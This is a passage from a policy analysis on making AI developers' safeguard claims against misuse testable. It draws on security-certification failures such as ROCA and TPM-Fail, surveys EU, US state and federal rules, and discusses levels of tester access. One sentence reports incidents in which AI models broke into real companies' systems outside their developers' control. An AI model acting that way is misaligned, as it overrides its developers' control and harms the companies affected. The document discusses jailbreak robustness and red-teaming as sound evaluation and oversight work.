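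Publishing the exact tests is another practice that would need to change. Because the Common Criteria tests are public, Patel advises vendors to run them before the laboratory does. This does no harm with cipher suites, since a router that accepts all twelve in the vendor's own test does support them. But if a developer trained its classifiers on published test requests, they could pass and still miss a paraphrase. The methodology already has a rule for this problem. When evaluators check only a sample of the evidence, they shouldn't tell the developer in advance exactly what the sample contains, and if they find a systematic error, they draw a new sample after it is fixed. A misuse profile could likewise publish the kinds of request and the marking scheme but keep the actual requests secret.

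Patel also wants devices to record why they rejected something. A laboratory testing a chatbot would need the same information to tell whether a rejection came from the model or a classifier. The developer should give this information only to the laboratory, because giving it to every user would help attackers find the weakest layer. The laboratory should also be able to switch layers off, as OpenAI in effect allowed when it gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers.

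Who writes the profile may matter more than any of these details. Anthropic decided what "robust to persistent attempts" meant in its own policy. If insurers, public-health agencies and business customers wrote the requirements, a developer could still argue that these were too strict, but only before the test.

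## What happened to certified products

Certified products have the kind of written claim that Fable 5 lacked, and independent laboratories have tested them. Outsiders have still found serious flaws in these products, sometimes in the functions that the certificates covered.

### ROCA

An RSA encryption key is safe only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers behind it. In October 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues) showed that a library from the chipmaker Infineon chose its primes from far too small a set. An attacker would need at most about 100 years on one processor, or about five weeks on a thousand, to find the primes behind a common type of key. The paper estimates that the flaw, known as ROCA, affected at least tens of millions of devices.

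Germany's federal cybersecurity office had certified the library. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. According to Patel, the evaluations of affected chips had claimed resistance even to attackers with high potential, so a more demanding claim would not have helped. The evaluators' search was limited, and outsiders apparently never got to review the method.

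Certification may even have encouraged this secrecy. Common Criteria's attack-potential score rises by as much as 11 points when an attack needs closely held design information, so a vendor can improve its rating by hiding its design. But this secrecy may offer little protection. Bernstein and Lange (2017) describe in *Reconstructing ROCA* how they worked out the attack's main ideas within a day from a partial announcement. A developer that counts the secrecy of its classifiers as protection takes a similar risk.

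### TPM-Fail and Minerva

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip or program that guards a computer's cryptographic keys. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) found that a chip from STMicroelectronics signed messages slightly faster when a secret random number used in the signature began with zeros. With full control of the computer, they timed about 40,000 signatures in 80 minutes and calculated the signing key from the fastest 35.

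The chip's protection profile explicitly required resistance to timing attacks, so the claim was precise and relevant, but it was false. Better testing could have caught the flaw, but a more detailed claim would not have helped. Attacks also improve after a product is tested. Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Best Cryptographic Attack* reports that a later method needed only 900 signatures on the TPM-Fail data.

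That method came from research on Minerva, a similar flaw in a certified smart card. CRoCS's *Minerva*, a page by the Czech researchers who found the flaw, says they recovered the card's key from 2,100 signatures in about 30 minutes. This time no certificate was false. The card's certificate left the signing function out of its security requirements. A separate certificate covered the cryptographic toolbox inside the card, and its security target warned that some fast functions "must not be used for secure data", but the card used them anyway. If the card's claim had covered signing, the laboratory would have had to test it, which could well have prevented this failure.

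### The paperclip and the $25,000 requirement

In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) studied two widely used British card terminals, bought online for under $20 each. Visa had approved both. Its rules required vendors to show that a terminal met at least one of four conditions, one of which was that defeating the tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per device. Drimer and colleagues intercepted card details and PINs with a bent paperclip on one terminal and a needle on the other, and concluded that neither met any of the conditions.

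Visa's requirement specified a figure for the attacker's budget, but the evaluators had greatly overestimated the cost of an attack. APACS, the British banks' trade association, replied that tampering was harder than the researchers described and that criminals had simpler methods. It kept the terminals in use and refused to name the laboratory that had evaluated one of them.

That terminal, made by Ingenico, was "Common Criteria evaluated" but not certified, meaning that a laboratory had examined it but no national scheme had reviewed the laboratory's work. Buyers could have seen this difference in a fuller claim, but the terminal would have been just as easy to open.

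### Who pays the laboratory

Drimer and colleagues blame the failure partly on incentives. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so it will tend to choose a cheap and lenient one, which gives laboratories a reason to become more lenient. The national bodies that license the laboratories appeared never to have withdrawn a licence.

The people who chose the terminals also didn't bear the full cost when the terminals failed. British banks often blamed customers for fraud. The banks had saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million cards by choosing a type that couldn't encrypt the PIN.

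GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw certification at the time, answered that its involvement in each evaluation prevents a race to the bottom. The Ingenico case can't refute this, because GCHQ had no part in it. Products with the ROCA and TPM-Fail flaws did pass evaluation under national schemes, but both flaws were hard to find, so they don't show that a laboratory was lenient. The economic critique gives a good reason to expect lenient testing, but these cases don't establish how often it happens.

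As a remedy, Drimer and colleagues proposed a mandatory reward for anyone who finds a vulnerability in certified equipment that the public has to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 or $100,000, depending on how strict the evaluation was. Anthropic's 2025 bounty also paid outsiders for successful attacks, but Anthropic set the amount and the rules itself. AI developers also choose many of their outside testers.

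### Matching certificates to known flaws

Famous cases can't show how common such failures are. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) compared 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, using a program that matched products by vendor, version number and similarity of name. Two researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

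At least one known flaw affected 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5.4%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (7.4%). About 59% of the flaws became public after certification. The other 41% were already public, but the records don't show whether the vendor had fixed them in the certified version.

These percentages are not failure rates. Only 684 certificates matched any product in the database, and 362 of those (53%) had a flaw. That figure is probably too high, because products often enter the database when somebody reports a flaw in them. The program also counted flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory never evaluated. Smart card makers rarely report flaws to the database, so Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of most of their analysis. The study has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show how much security certification adds.

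The study offers some evidence that stricter evaluation helps. For six of the nine assurance requirements studied, flaws tended to be less severe in products held to a stricter level (rank correlations from −0.24 to −0.35). The number of flaws hardly varied with strictness. Vendors may seek stricter evaluation for products that are simpler or better made to begin with, so the evaluation may not be the cause.

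One flaw can also affect many certificates. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found that 77 other certified products referred directly or indirectly to one chip with the ROCA flaw. Estonia's experience shows why a claim should list components. In June 2017, an incident report to EU members named two affected products. Estonia's identity card used a different chip with the same faulty library, and the government learned of the problem only in September. With a searchable list of components, the government could have found out sooner, though the list wouldn't have prevented the flaw.

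The security laboratory NinjaLab later found another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest level. If these had been 80 independent searches, each would probably have had less than a 4% chance of finding it. But evaluators can reuse earlier results for shared components, so there may have been far fewer than 80 new searches. For the same reason, an AI developer that lists many tests of the same classifier should say how many of them looked for new weaknesses.

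### Nine ways an evaluation fails

Patel sorts evaluation failures into nine classes. The taxonomy covers how evaluations fail but not how often. The first two columns below follow Patel, and the third, added here, shows whether a fuller claim would help.

| Failure | Main cause | Would a fuller claim help? |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary leaves out what customers use, or takes in parts the vendor can't document | Sales pressure, or consultants who want an easy evaluation | Yes, if buyers read it |
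| The product can't meet its protection profile | The vendor chose the profile before checking the product | No; the vendor has to change the product |
| The product doesn't do what its documents say | Staff copied old documents or worked from specification sheets | No; the claim is clear but false |
| The records don't support the verdict | Nobody planned how to collect evidence | Partly, if it says how testers record each result |
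| The vendor can't vouch for its cryptography | Other companies made the components | Partly, if it lists them |
| Testing is most thorough where it is easiest | Designers didn't plan for testing | Yes, if it gives the coverage of each requirement |
| Vulnerability analysis assumes a weak attacker | Evaluators have limited time and methods | Partly; it warns buyers but finds no flaws |
| The instructions don't produce the tested configuration | Nobody tried them on a new device | No; somebody has to test the instructions |
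| The product or its settings change after certification | A certificate covers one moment | Partly; an expiry date limits the damage |

Patel attributes seven of these failures to decisions that product teams could make differently. The other two, change after certification and the assumption that attackers are weak, come from how certification works.

### Boundaries that leave out what customers use

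Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera whose certification report said that attackers had "no chance" to connect malicious devices to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection. They also cite a critique of a certified version of Windows whose evaluation assumed that users weren't hostile.

An AI developer could draw a similar boundary by testing only chat, even if many of its customers run agents with tools. Naming the tested access mode would make the claim accurate, but a buyer might not notice what it omits. A better claim would list every access mode on sale, with its share of traffic and whether the developer tested it.

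### Vulnerability analysis against a weak attacker

The American scheme requires resistance only to attackers with basic potential, who have limited time, standard equipment and public information. Patel points out that certified products attract much stronger attackers. Evaluators also search for known flaws by name, so they can't look up an old library's flaws if they don't know the product contains that library.

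Stating the assumed attacker gives buyers more accurate expectations, and listing the components helps evaluators search for flaws. But no procedure guarantees that evaluators will find an unknown flaw, and they missed the ROCA flaw even under the stricter analysis. FAR.AI's test of fixed jailbreak techniques similarly can't guarantee that unknown flaws will be found.

### Uneven testing and the evidence for a refusal

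Some requirements concern failures that an evaluator can't cause from outside, such as a broken source of random numbers. The vendor may then supply a modified version for the test, which differs slightly from the product on sale. Evaluators also usually check one requirement at a time, so they can miss flaws that appear only when two functions interact. A safeguard test could similarly cover long conversations and tool use separately but never together. Reporting the coverage of each combination would reveal this gap, but the missing tests would still need funding.

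Refusals are harder to document than successes. If an evaluator logs in to a router, the login shows that the necessary steps worked. A failed login could mean that the router rejected a wrong password, the connection timed out, or the login service crashed. Encrypted traffic doesn't reveal which happened, and the screen doesn't display the password, so the evidence depends partly on the evaluator's notes.

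A paired test removes some of the doubt. The evaluator logs in with the correct password, then tries again with only the password changed. A safeguard tester could pair each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length and format. If the model answers only the harmless one, the format probably didn't cause the refusal. The test still provides little evidence about how the model would respond to other wordings.

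### Changes after the certificate is issued

Owners can move a product out of its certified configuration without noticing. An administrator may enable an old encryption method for one customer or forget to undo a temporary setting. The certificate stays the same, and Patel observes that nobody is responsible for checking for such changes. Changes are easier to track in a hosted AI model, because the developer runs the safeguards itself and can record every change. But business customers add their own instructions and tools, which the developer's tests may not have covered.

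Vendors can add small changes to a certificate through maintenance updates. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to products in which a flaw became known after certification. One update, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Several others included the claim that a flaw lay outside the evaluated boundary, but the reasons were given only in a private report.

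An expiry date would limit how long buyers rely on an old result. Germany and the Netherlands already require a new evaluation every 18 months for the oldest certificate in a chain of certified components. This gives evaluators another chance to find a flaw, but 18 months is far too long an interval for classifiers that a developer retrains every night.

### The case for certification

Certification still prevents some failures. Patel argues that the search for known flaws reliably catches simple ones and those inherited from older components, provided the vendor lists its components honestly. Testing also forces vendors to make corrections, and some published security targets show that vendors amended claims their products didn't meet. These successes attract less attention than ROCA because the flaws never reach customers.

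Defenders of certification can also point out that its main limits are documented. A careful reader could have found the warning about Minerva's fast functions or the camera's trusted network. This defence is weaker when the explanation is in a private report. Patel also doubts that buyers would read more detail if they had it.

Precise documents also help people identify which certified products a newly discovered vulnerability affects. The TPM-Fail paper identified one affected Common Criteria certificate. Janovsky and colleagues compared product names and firmware versions and found six certificates that matched the vulnerable versions. If AI developers named the classifier versions behind each safeguard claim, outsiders could similarly work out which claims a new jailbreak affects.

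## What laws, codes and proposed rules ask developers to state

Vendors of certified products write precise claims because the certification scheme requires them to. A law could require an AI developer to have safeguards, to describe them, or to prove that they stop a particular attacker. A developer could meet the first duty without documenting its safeguards, and the second by accurately describing weak ones. Only the third would require a claim that an outsider could refute. The main European and American instruments impose the first two duties to varying degrees, but none requires proof that safeguards stop a named attacker from misusing a model.

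### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with large-scale cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who chaired the drafting, turn this duty into detailed commitments in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show by other means that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

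Measure 5.1 requires signatories to implement appropriate safeguards, which includes making them "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Signatories must also take account of how they release and distribute the model. The measure doesn't specify how skilled the adversary is, how long they try, or how often they may succeed.

The Code is much more precise about people who steal model weights. Under Measure 6.1, a signatory must name the attackers that its security is meant to stop, and these must include "non-state external threats". The glossary defines this group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. This is almost the same attacker as in RAND's SL3. An outsider could ask whether a company's network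 would stop such a team, but the Code defines no comparable attacker for the company's chatbot.

The Code addresses people who misuse a model indirectly, through the risk scenarios that each signatory must write. When a signatory measures what its model can do, its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in the relevant scenario. But the signatory decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. If a scenario mentions only "a malicious actor", the testers have little indication of how skilled they must be.

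The duty to describe is far more demanding. Before release, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which has to include much of what a tester would need:

- the versions on sale and how their safeguards differ
- the topics on which the model should refuse instructions
- how the signatory ran and scored each relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs
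- the safeguards, how they satisfy Measure 5.1, and their limitations
- the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for releasing the model would no longer hold

The last item amounts to a statement of validity conditions. Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards listed things to monitor but gave no levels that would count as failure. A regulator could use this provision to ask for those levels, though a signatory could still give an answer as vague as "a material change in the threat".

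The signatory must update the report if something materially undermines its argument. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. A developer that retrains its classifiers every night would not normally have to report each new version, so the AI Office's copy may describe classifiers that are no longer in use.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The signatory can remove from the summary commercially sensitive details and any whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. A signatory could therefore give the AI Office a complete safeguard claim but give its insurer only a vague one.

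Of the Code's rules, those on testing come closest to requiring proof that safeguards work. Signatories must attack their own safeguards with state-of-the-art techniques, and test more thoroughly the more their argument for release depends on those safeguards. They must also engage independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or they have searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code sets no threshold that safeguards must meet. Each signatory has to define measurable risk tiers, but these are based mainly on what the model can do, not on how well the safeguards work, and the final risk estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate".

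### Two statements under Measure 5.1

Suppose two developers must explain to the AI Office how their safeguards against biological misuse satisfy Measure 5.1. Both statements are invented.

> **Developer A:** We train the model to refuse harmful biological requests, and we screen its inputs and outputs. We offer the model only on our own servers, so the screening covers every user. Our red team attacked these safeguards with current jailbreak and fine-tuning techniques, and we fixed the weaknesses it found. We rate the remaining risk as moderate, which is acceptable under our framework. A determined attacker may still succeed.

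> **Developer B:** We use refusal training, input and output classifiers, and account bans. An adult without biology training who uses the chat app or API and spends up to 100 hours and $30,000 has at most a 5% chance of getting useful answers to 20 of our 40 test requests about ten listed pathogens. We gave 59 such people the full budget, and all failed. We do not offer fine-tuning. This claim applies to the safeguards as of 1 March and lapses if anyone publishes a universal jailbreak.

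Each developer describes its safeguards, reports an adversarial test and takes account of how it distributes the model, so both statements fit the wording of the measure. Developer A would also have to include its test results in the Model Report, and the AI Office might find them unconvincing. But no result would contradict Developer A's statement, which doesn't rule out even a novice getting past the safeguards in an afternoon.

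Developer B's claim is specific enough for a repeat test to count against it. If a laboratory repeated the test with 59 new people and seven succeeded, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because if the true chance of success were 5%, seven or more people would succeed less than 3% of the time.

Developer B has also paid for 5,900 hours of testing and made a claim that the regulator could use against it. The Code allows this kind of claim but gives developers little reason to make one, since Developer A's statement fits the same measure.

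### Enforcement by the AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrections, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

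The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

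These requests followed several incidents in which AI models had broken into real companies' systems. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions covered how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. The incidents mainly concerned models acting outside their developers' control, not customers getting past safeguards, so the reported questions don't establish what "sufficiently robust" means for a jailbreak.

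The office also prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues with developers, which the European Commission describes as its "first tool of choice". These may well improve safeguards, since engineers can discuss weaknesses they would never publish, but outsiders can't learn from a private dialogue what standard the company had to meet.

In November, The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders in an open letter to go further. According to Uuk, the signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results. They also ask the Commission to follow its information requests by using its other powers, from evaluations to fines. Staffing could limit this work. Pisonero Hernández reported before the powers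 took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" topics that include safeguards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the use of third parties to assess whether the safeguards work. A developer could arguably satisfy the requirement on third parties by explaining that it seldom uses them.

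The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It doesn't specify who might cause the incident or what chance of success would be too high.

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Large developers' model reports include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The office also receives assessments of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, but not from misuse by customers.

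In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature says it aims to increase transparency and recognises that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The Act mostly leaves that care to the developers, but it prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. The state's Attorney General can therefore sue over a materially false or misleading safeguard claim about such a risk, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

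This rule could make developers less precise, because "our safeguards are appropriate" is much harder to disprove than "at most 5% of novices succeed". The Act reduces this danger by exempting statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had run Developer B's test honestly would have a good defence if the number turned out to be wrong, but cautious lawyers might still prefer Developer A's wording.

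Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments she signed in March 2026 bring it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state's Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can each enforce some of the duties.

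The new office can also make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If that power extends to the content of safety frameworks, the office could require each developer to name the attackers, access modes and success criterion behind its safeguard claims. This would give outsiders much more to check and would not require a new statute.

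The original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, went beyond disclosure by requiring appropriate safeguards and prohibiting the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was reasonable, since a developer can infer little from "unreasonable risk" about how good its classifiers must be. The amendments could have addressed this by defining the required protection, but they replaced the bill's main safety duties with California's approach, which relies on developers to describe what they do. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that lawmakers at first refused to accept such a significant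 weakening and won some changes.

### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for early government access to advanced models. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, and developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The NSA also runs classified benchmarks, as Ropes & Gray (2026) note. Some developers had already agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access, according to EY.

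The order mainly concerns what a model can do, especially in cybersecurity, and that capability determines whether the framework covers the model. The published descriptions include no requirement that developers state which attackers their safeguards stop. Government testers with early access could try to find this out, and they might learn more than any reader of a system card. But their access comes with confidentiality protections, and an insurer can't use a classified benchmark.

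The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for Fable 5, so developers may be unsure how voluntary the framework is. Developers also can't easily find out what the government expects. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

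### Guidance from NIST and security standards

The guidance that most directly addresses misuse is AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The second public draft, released in January 2025, recommends that developers identify who might misuse a model and for what, decide how much misuse risk is unacceptable, use red teams to test whether those people could get past the safeguards, and publish information about the results.

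A developer that followed all of this guidance would have stated most of what a safeguard claim must specify. But the guidance is voluntary, and it lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Security standards for AI mostly address attacks on the system itself. ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 223 in 2025, building on a voluntary British code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and deal with threats such as poisoned training data and instructions hidden in documents that the system reads. The UK government calls security "a key safeguard against misuse" in its account of the British code. That is true when the misuse begins with a break-in or a stolen model. However, a chatbot could satisfy the standard and still help a paying customer plan an attack, because the customer would not need to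 tamper with the system.

A certificate of compliance with TS 104 223 would therefore support an assumption behind a safeguard claim, for instance that nobody has altered the classifiers, but not the claim itself.

### The duties compared

The table shows what each instrument requires or recommends on safeguards against misuse by users.

| Element | EU Code | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | June 2026 order | NIST AI 800-1 | ETSI TS 104 223 |
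|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Binding in California; in New York from January 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Duty to have safeguards | Yes: "sufficiently robust" | Only those in the developer's own framework | No | Recommended | For security, not misuse |
| Covered pathways | Risk scenarios and topics to refuse | Approach to catastrophic risks | None | Recommended | Attacks on the system |
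| Attacker profile | Required for theft; for misuse, only through scenarios | None | None | Recommended | People who attack the system |
| Access modes | Versions on sale and their safeguards | None | None | Partly recommended | None for misuse |
| Evaluation protocol | Methods, scoring and samples | Summaries of assessments and results | Classified benchmarks of capability | Recommended | Security testing |
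| Success criterion | No pass mark | None | None published | The developer's own limit on risk | None for misuse |
| Validity conditions | When the argument for release would fail | New report after a substantial change to the model | None | Partly recommended | None for misuse |
| Who receives the information | AI Office; a summary for the public | Mainly the public, with redactions | Federal government, in confidence | The public, where appropriate | Mainly operators and users |
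| Who may check | AI Office and outside evaluators | State authorities, mainly through enforcement | Federal testers, if the developer agrees | Nobody by right | Nobody by right |

The attacker row shows the largest gap. NIST's guidance covers misusers most directly but has no legal force, and California's binding law does not mention misusers' skill or resources. The Code has a suitable definition of an attacker but applies it only to theft.

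### Bills that would require more than disclosure

California's legislature tried to require developers to have safeguards before it settled for SB 53. Its earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms, and required annual independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The law firm Fisher Phillips says the bill drew criticism for "heavy-handed mandates" and describes SB 53 as a change of strategy.

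SB 1047 would have let a court decide after a disaster whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Courts apply such standards to doctors and carmakers, and the threat of liability can encourage safety without a list of tests. But an outsider could not have used the standard before a disaster to determine which attackers the safeguards should stop, so a developer's safeguard claim could have stayed vague even under a strong duty to have safeguards.

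US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they take part in a federal testing programme. The programme would give the government evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's choice of tests, but officials would still need to decide what result was good enough.

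The UK government has also promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Until those requirements take effect, its AI Security Institute depends on the companies' cooperation.

### Flexible or precise wording

Samwald and colleagues defend flexible wording in the Code's recitals. They think it is still unsettled how best to make these models safe, and they want developers to get credit for new methods that work at least as well as established ones.

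The history of Anthropic's classifiers supports their argument. A law requiring the company's 2025 design, which used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, would have ruled out the single classifier that performed better a year later.

Another problem with fixed tests is that developers could train their models on any test requests a law published. Under the Code, keeping test data out of training is part of a sound evaluation.

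Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, thinks the Code leaves developers too free to decide what counts as an adequate justification, though she agrees that fixed safety standards may be the wrong target while the technology moves so fast. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when it measured what Astra could do. This assumes that the model could have done the tasks it refused, so it errs towards overstating the danger. The choice is defensible, but it is a judgement about which error is worse, and OpenAI's system card presents it like any other technical detail.

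Her remedy is for the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements. Each developer would have to state and justify its decision at every point, but could decide as it liked. The AI Office could then compare companies and question the ones that differed from the rest.

People with quite different aims support precise wording. Hochul wanted developers to know what the law required. Stelling and colleagues want measurable levels of protection so that outsiders can hold developers to their commitments. The open letter to EU leaders calls for the capacity to verify companies' claims, and a regulator can verify only claims that are specific enough to be shown false.

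Much of this disagreement disappears if the law treats methods and goals separately. The case for leaving methods open is strong, because they change quickly. The case for leaving the attacker profile and success criterion open is weaker, because a developer can improve its classifiers every night and still aim to stop the same novice working for 100 hours. The Code's rules on theft roughly follow this approach. They define a minimum attacker and list security measures, but let a signatory replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

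Taking the same approach to misuse would have drawbacks. The definition of the attacker would need regular revision, because better tools make novices more capable. Some developers would also aim only for the legal minimum. But the AI Office could then ask Developer A whether its safeguards stop the defined attacker, and Developer A could not simply answer that they are "moderate" or "appropriate".

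## What outside checkers are allowed to see

Developer B's claim names an attacker, a budget and a success criterion, but a member of the public could check only part of it. Anyone with an account can ask forbidden questions and count the answers. They can't always tell whether the model or a classifier refused, how detailed an answer would have been without safeguards, or whether the developer tested the system that customers now use. A tester needs the developer's help to learn these things.

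### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide the help given to outside checkers into access to the model, information about it, and time. They propose three levels of access, which they believe match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), the tester has black-box access, meaning they can send requests and read the answers. They also get a version of the model without refusal training, can switch the classifiers on and off, and learn how the filters work and how well they perform. AL2 adds grey-box access, which lets the tester fine-tune the model, view the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer, and see how the classifiers responded to each message. At AL3, the tester has white-box access and can examine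 the model's internal activations, test the classifiers separately, and learn the thresholds at which they block. Testers get at least 20 working days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3.

A developer can give testers full access to a model without handing over the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which a tester can run any process on the model without copying it.

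The next table applies these levels to the slots of a safeguard claim.

| Slot | Least access needed to check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A, attackers | An ordinary account | The tester needs suitable people more than deeper access |
| M, access modes | An ordinary account on each mode; AL2 for fine-tuning before release | Safeguards differ between modes |
| P, covered pathways | AL1 | The unguarded model shows whether safeguards or ignorance prevented an answer |
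| B, budget | AL1 | An ordinary user may reach a usage limit or a ban long before 100 hours |
| S, success criterion | AL1, if the criterion compares answers with an unguarded model's | The tester needs the unguarded answers |
| V, version | No level is enough | The tester sees only the system that the developer supplies |
| e, highest chance of success | AL1 for an estimate; AL2 or AL3 for a harder search | Deeper access helps a tester find rare attacks |

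AL1 therefore covers most of the claim, and deeper access mainly strengthens the evidence for e. Suppose a classifier blocks every message that it scores above 0.50, and a red team fails 300 times. If the blocked messages all scored 0.99, the team was probably far from success. If many scored 0.51, a small change of wording might have got one through. A tester needs to see the scores, not just the refusals, to distinguish these cases.

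According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes classifier scores, design details and lists of known weaknesses. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### The risks of giving access

Developers have security reasons to limit what testers see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents a matrix that rates eight kinds of access for risks such as model theft, jailbreaks and stolen passwords. A risk is "high" if the attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. The paper drew on 39 experts and three online workshops that RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, held between October and December 2025. The participants, who included evaluators, security specialists and staff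 from AI companies, helped build the matrix.

Permission to change the model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access in the matrix, where it is rated high for tampering, jailbreaks, real-world misuse and access that continues after the test should have ended. Sending queries and seeing evaluation results are the least risky overall, but queries are still rated high for jailbreaks. That rating is a weak reason to keep outside testers from querying a model already on sale, since every customer can query it too, but it matters more before release.

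The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and many of their supporting examples don't involve evaluators. In one that comes close, Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network. If a hosted model leaked in a similar way, people could run it without the developer's classifiers or bans.

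Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. The matrix also covers only the risks of giving testers access, not the weaknesses they would miss without it, so it is more useful for choosing precautions than for deciding whether to admit testers. The suggested precautions include passwords that expire automatically, fine-tuning in a sealed environment and agreed rules for reporting dangerous findings.

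### Who sets the terms of a test

Developers decide most of the terms of outside tests that need their cooperation. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that such tests nearly always ran under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that developers could substantially influence the tests' scope, timing and publication. Some testers published their own accounts, while Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them. Testers also depended on developers' goodwill for access to the next model, which gave them a reason to soften criticism.

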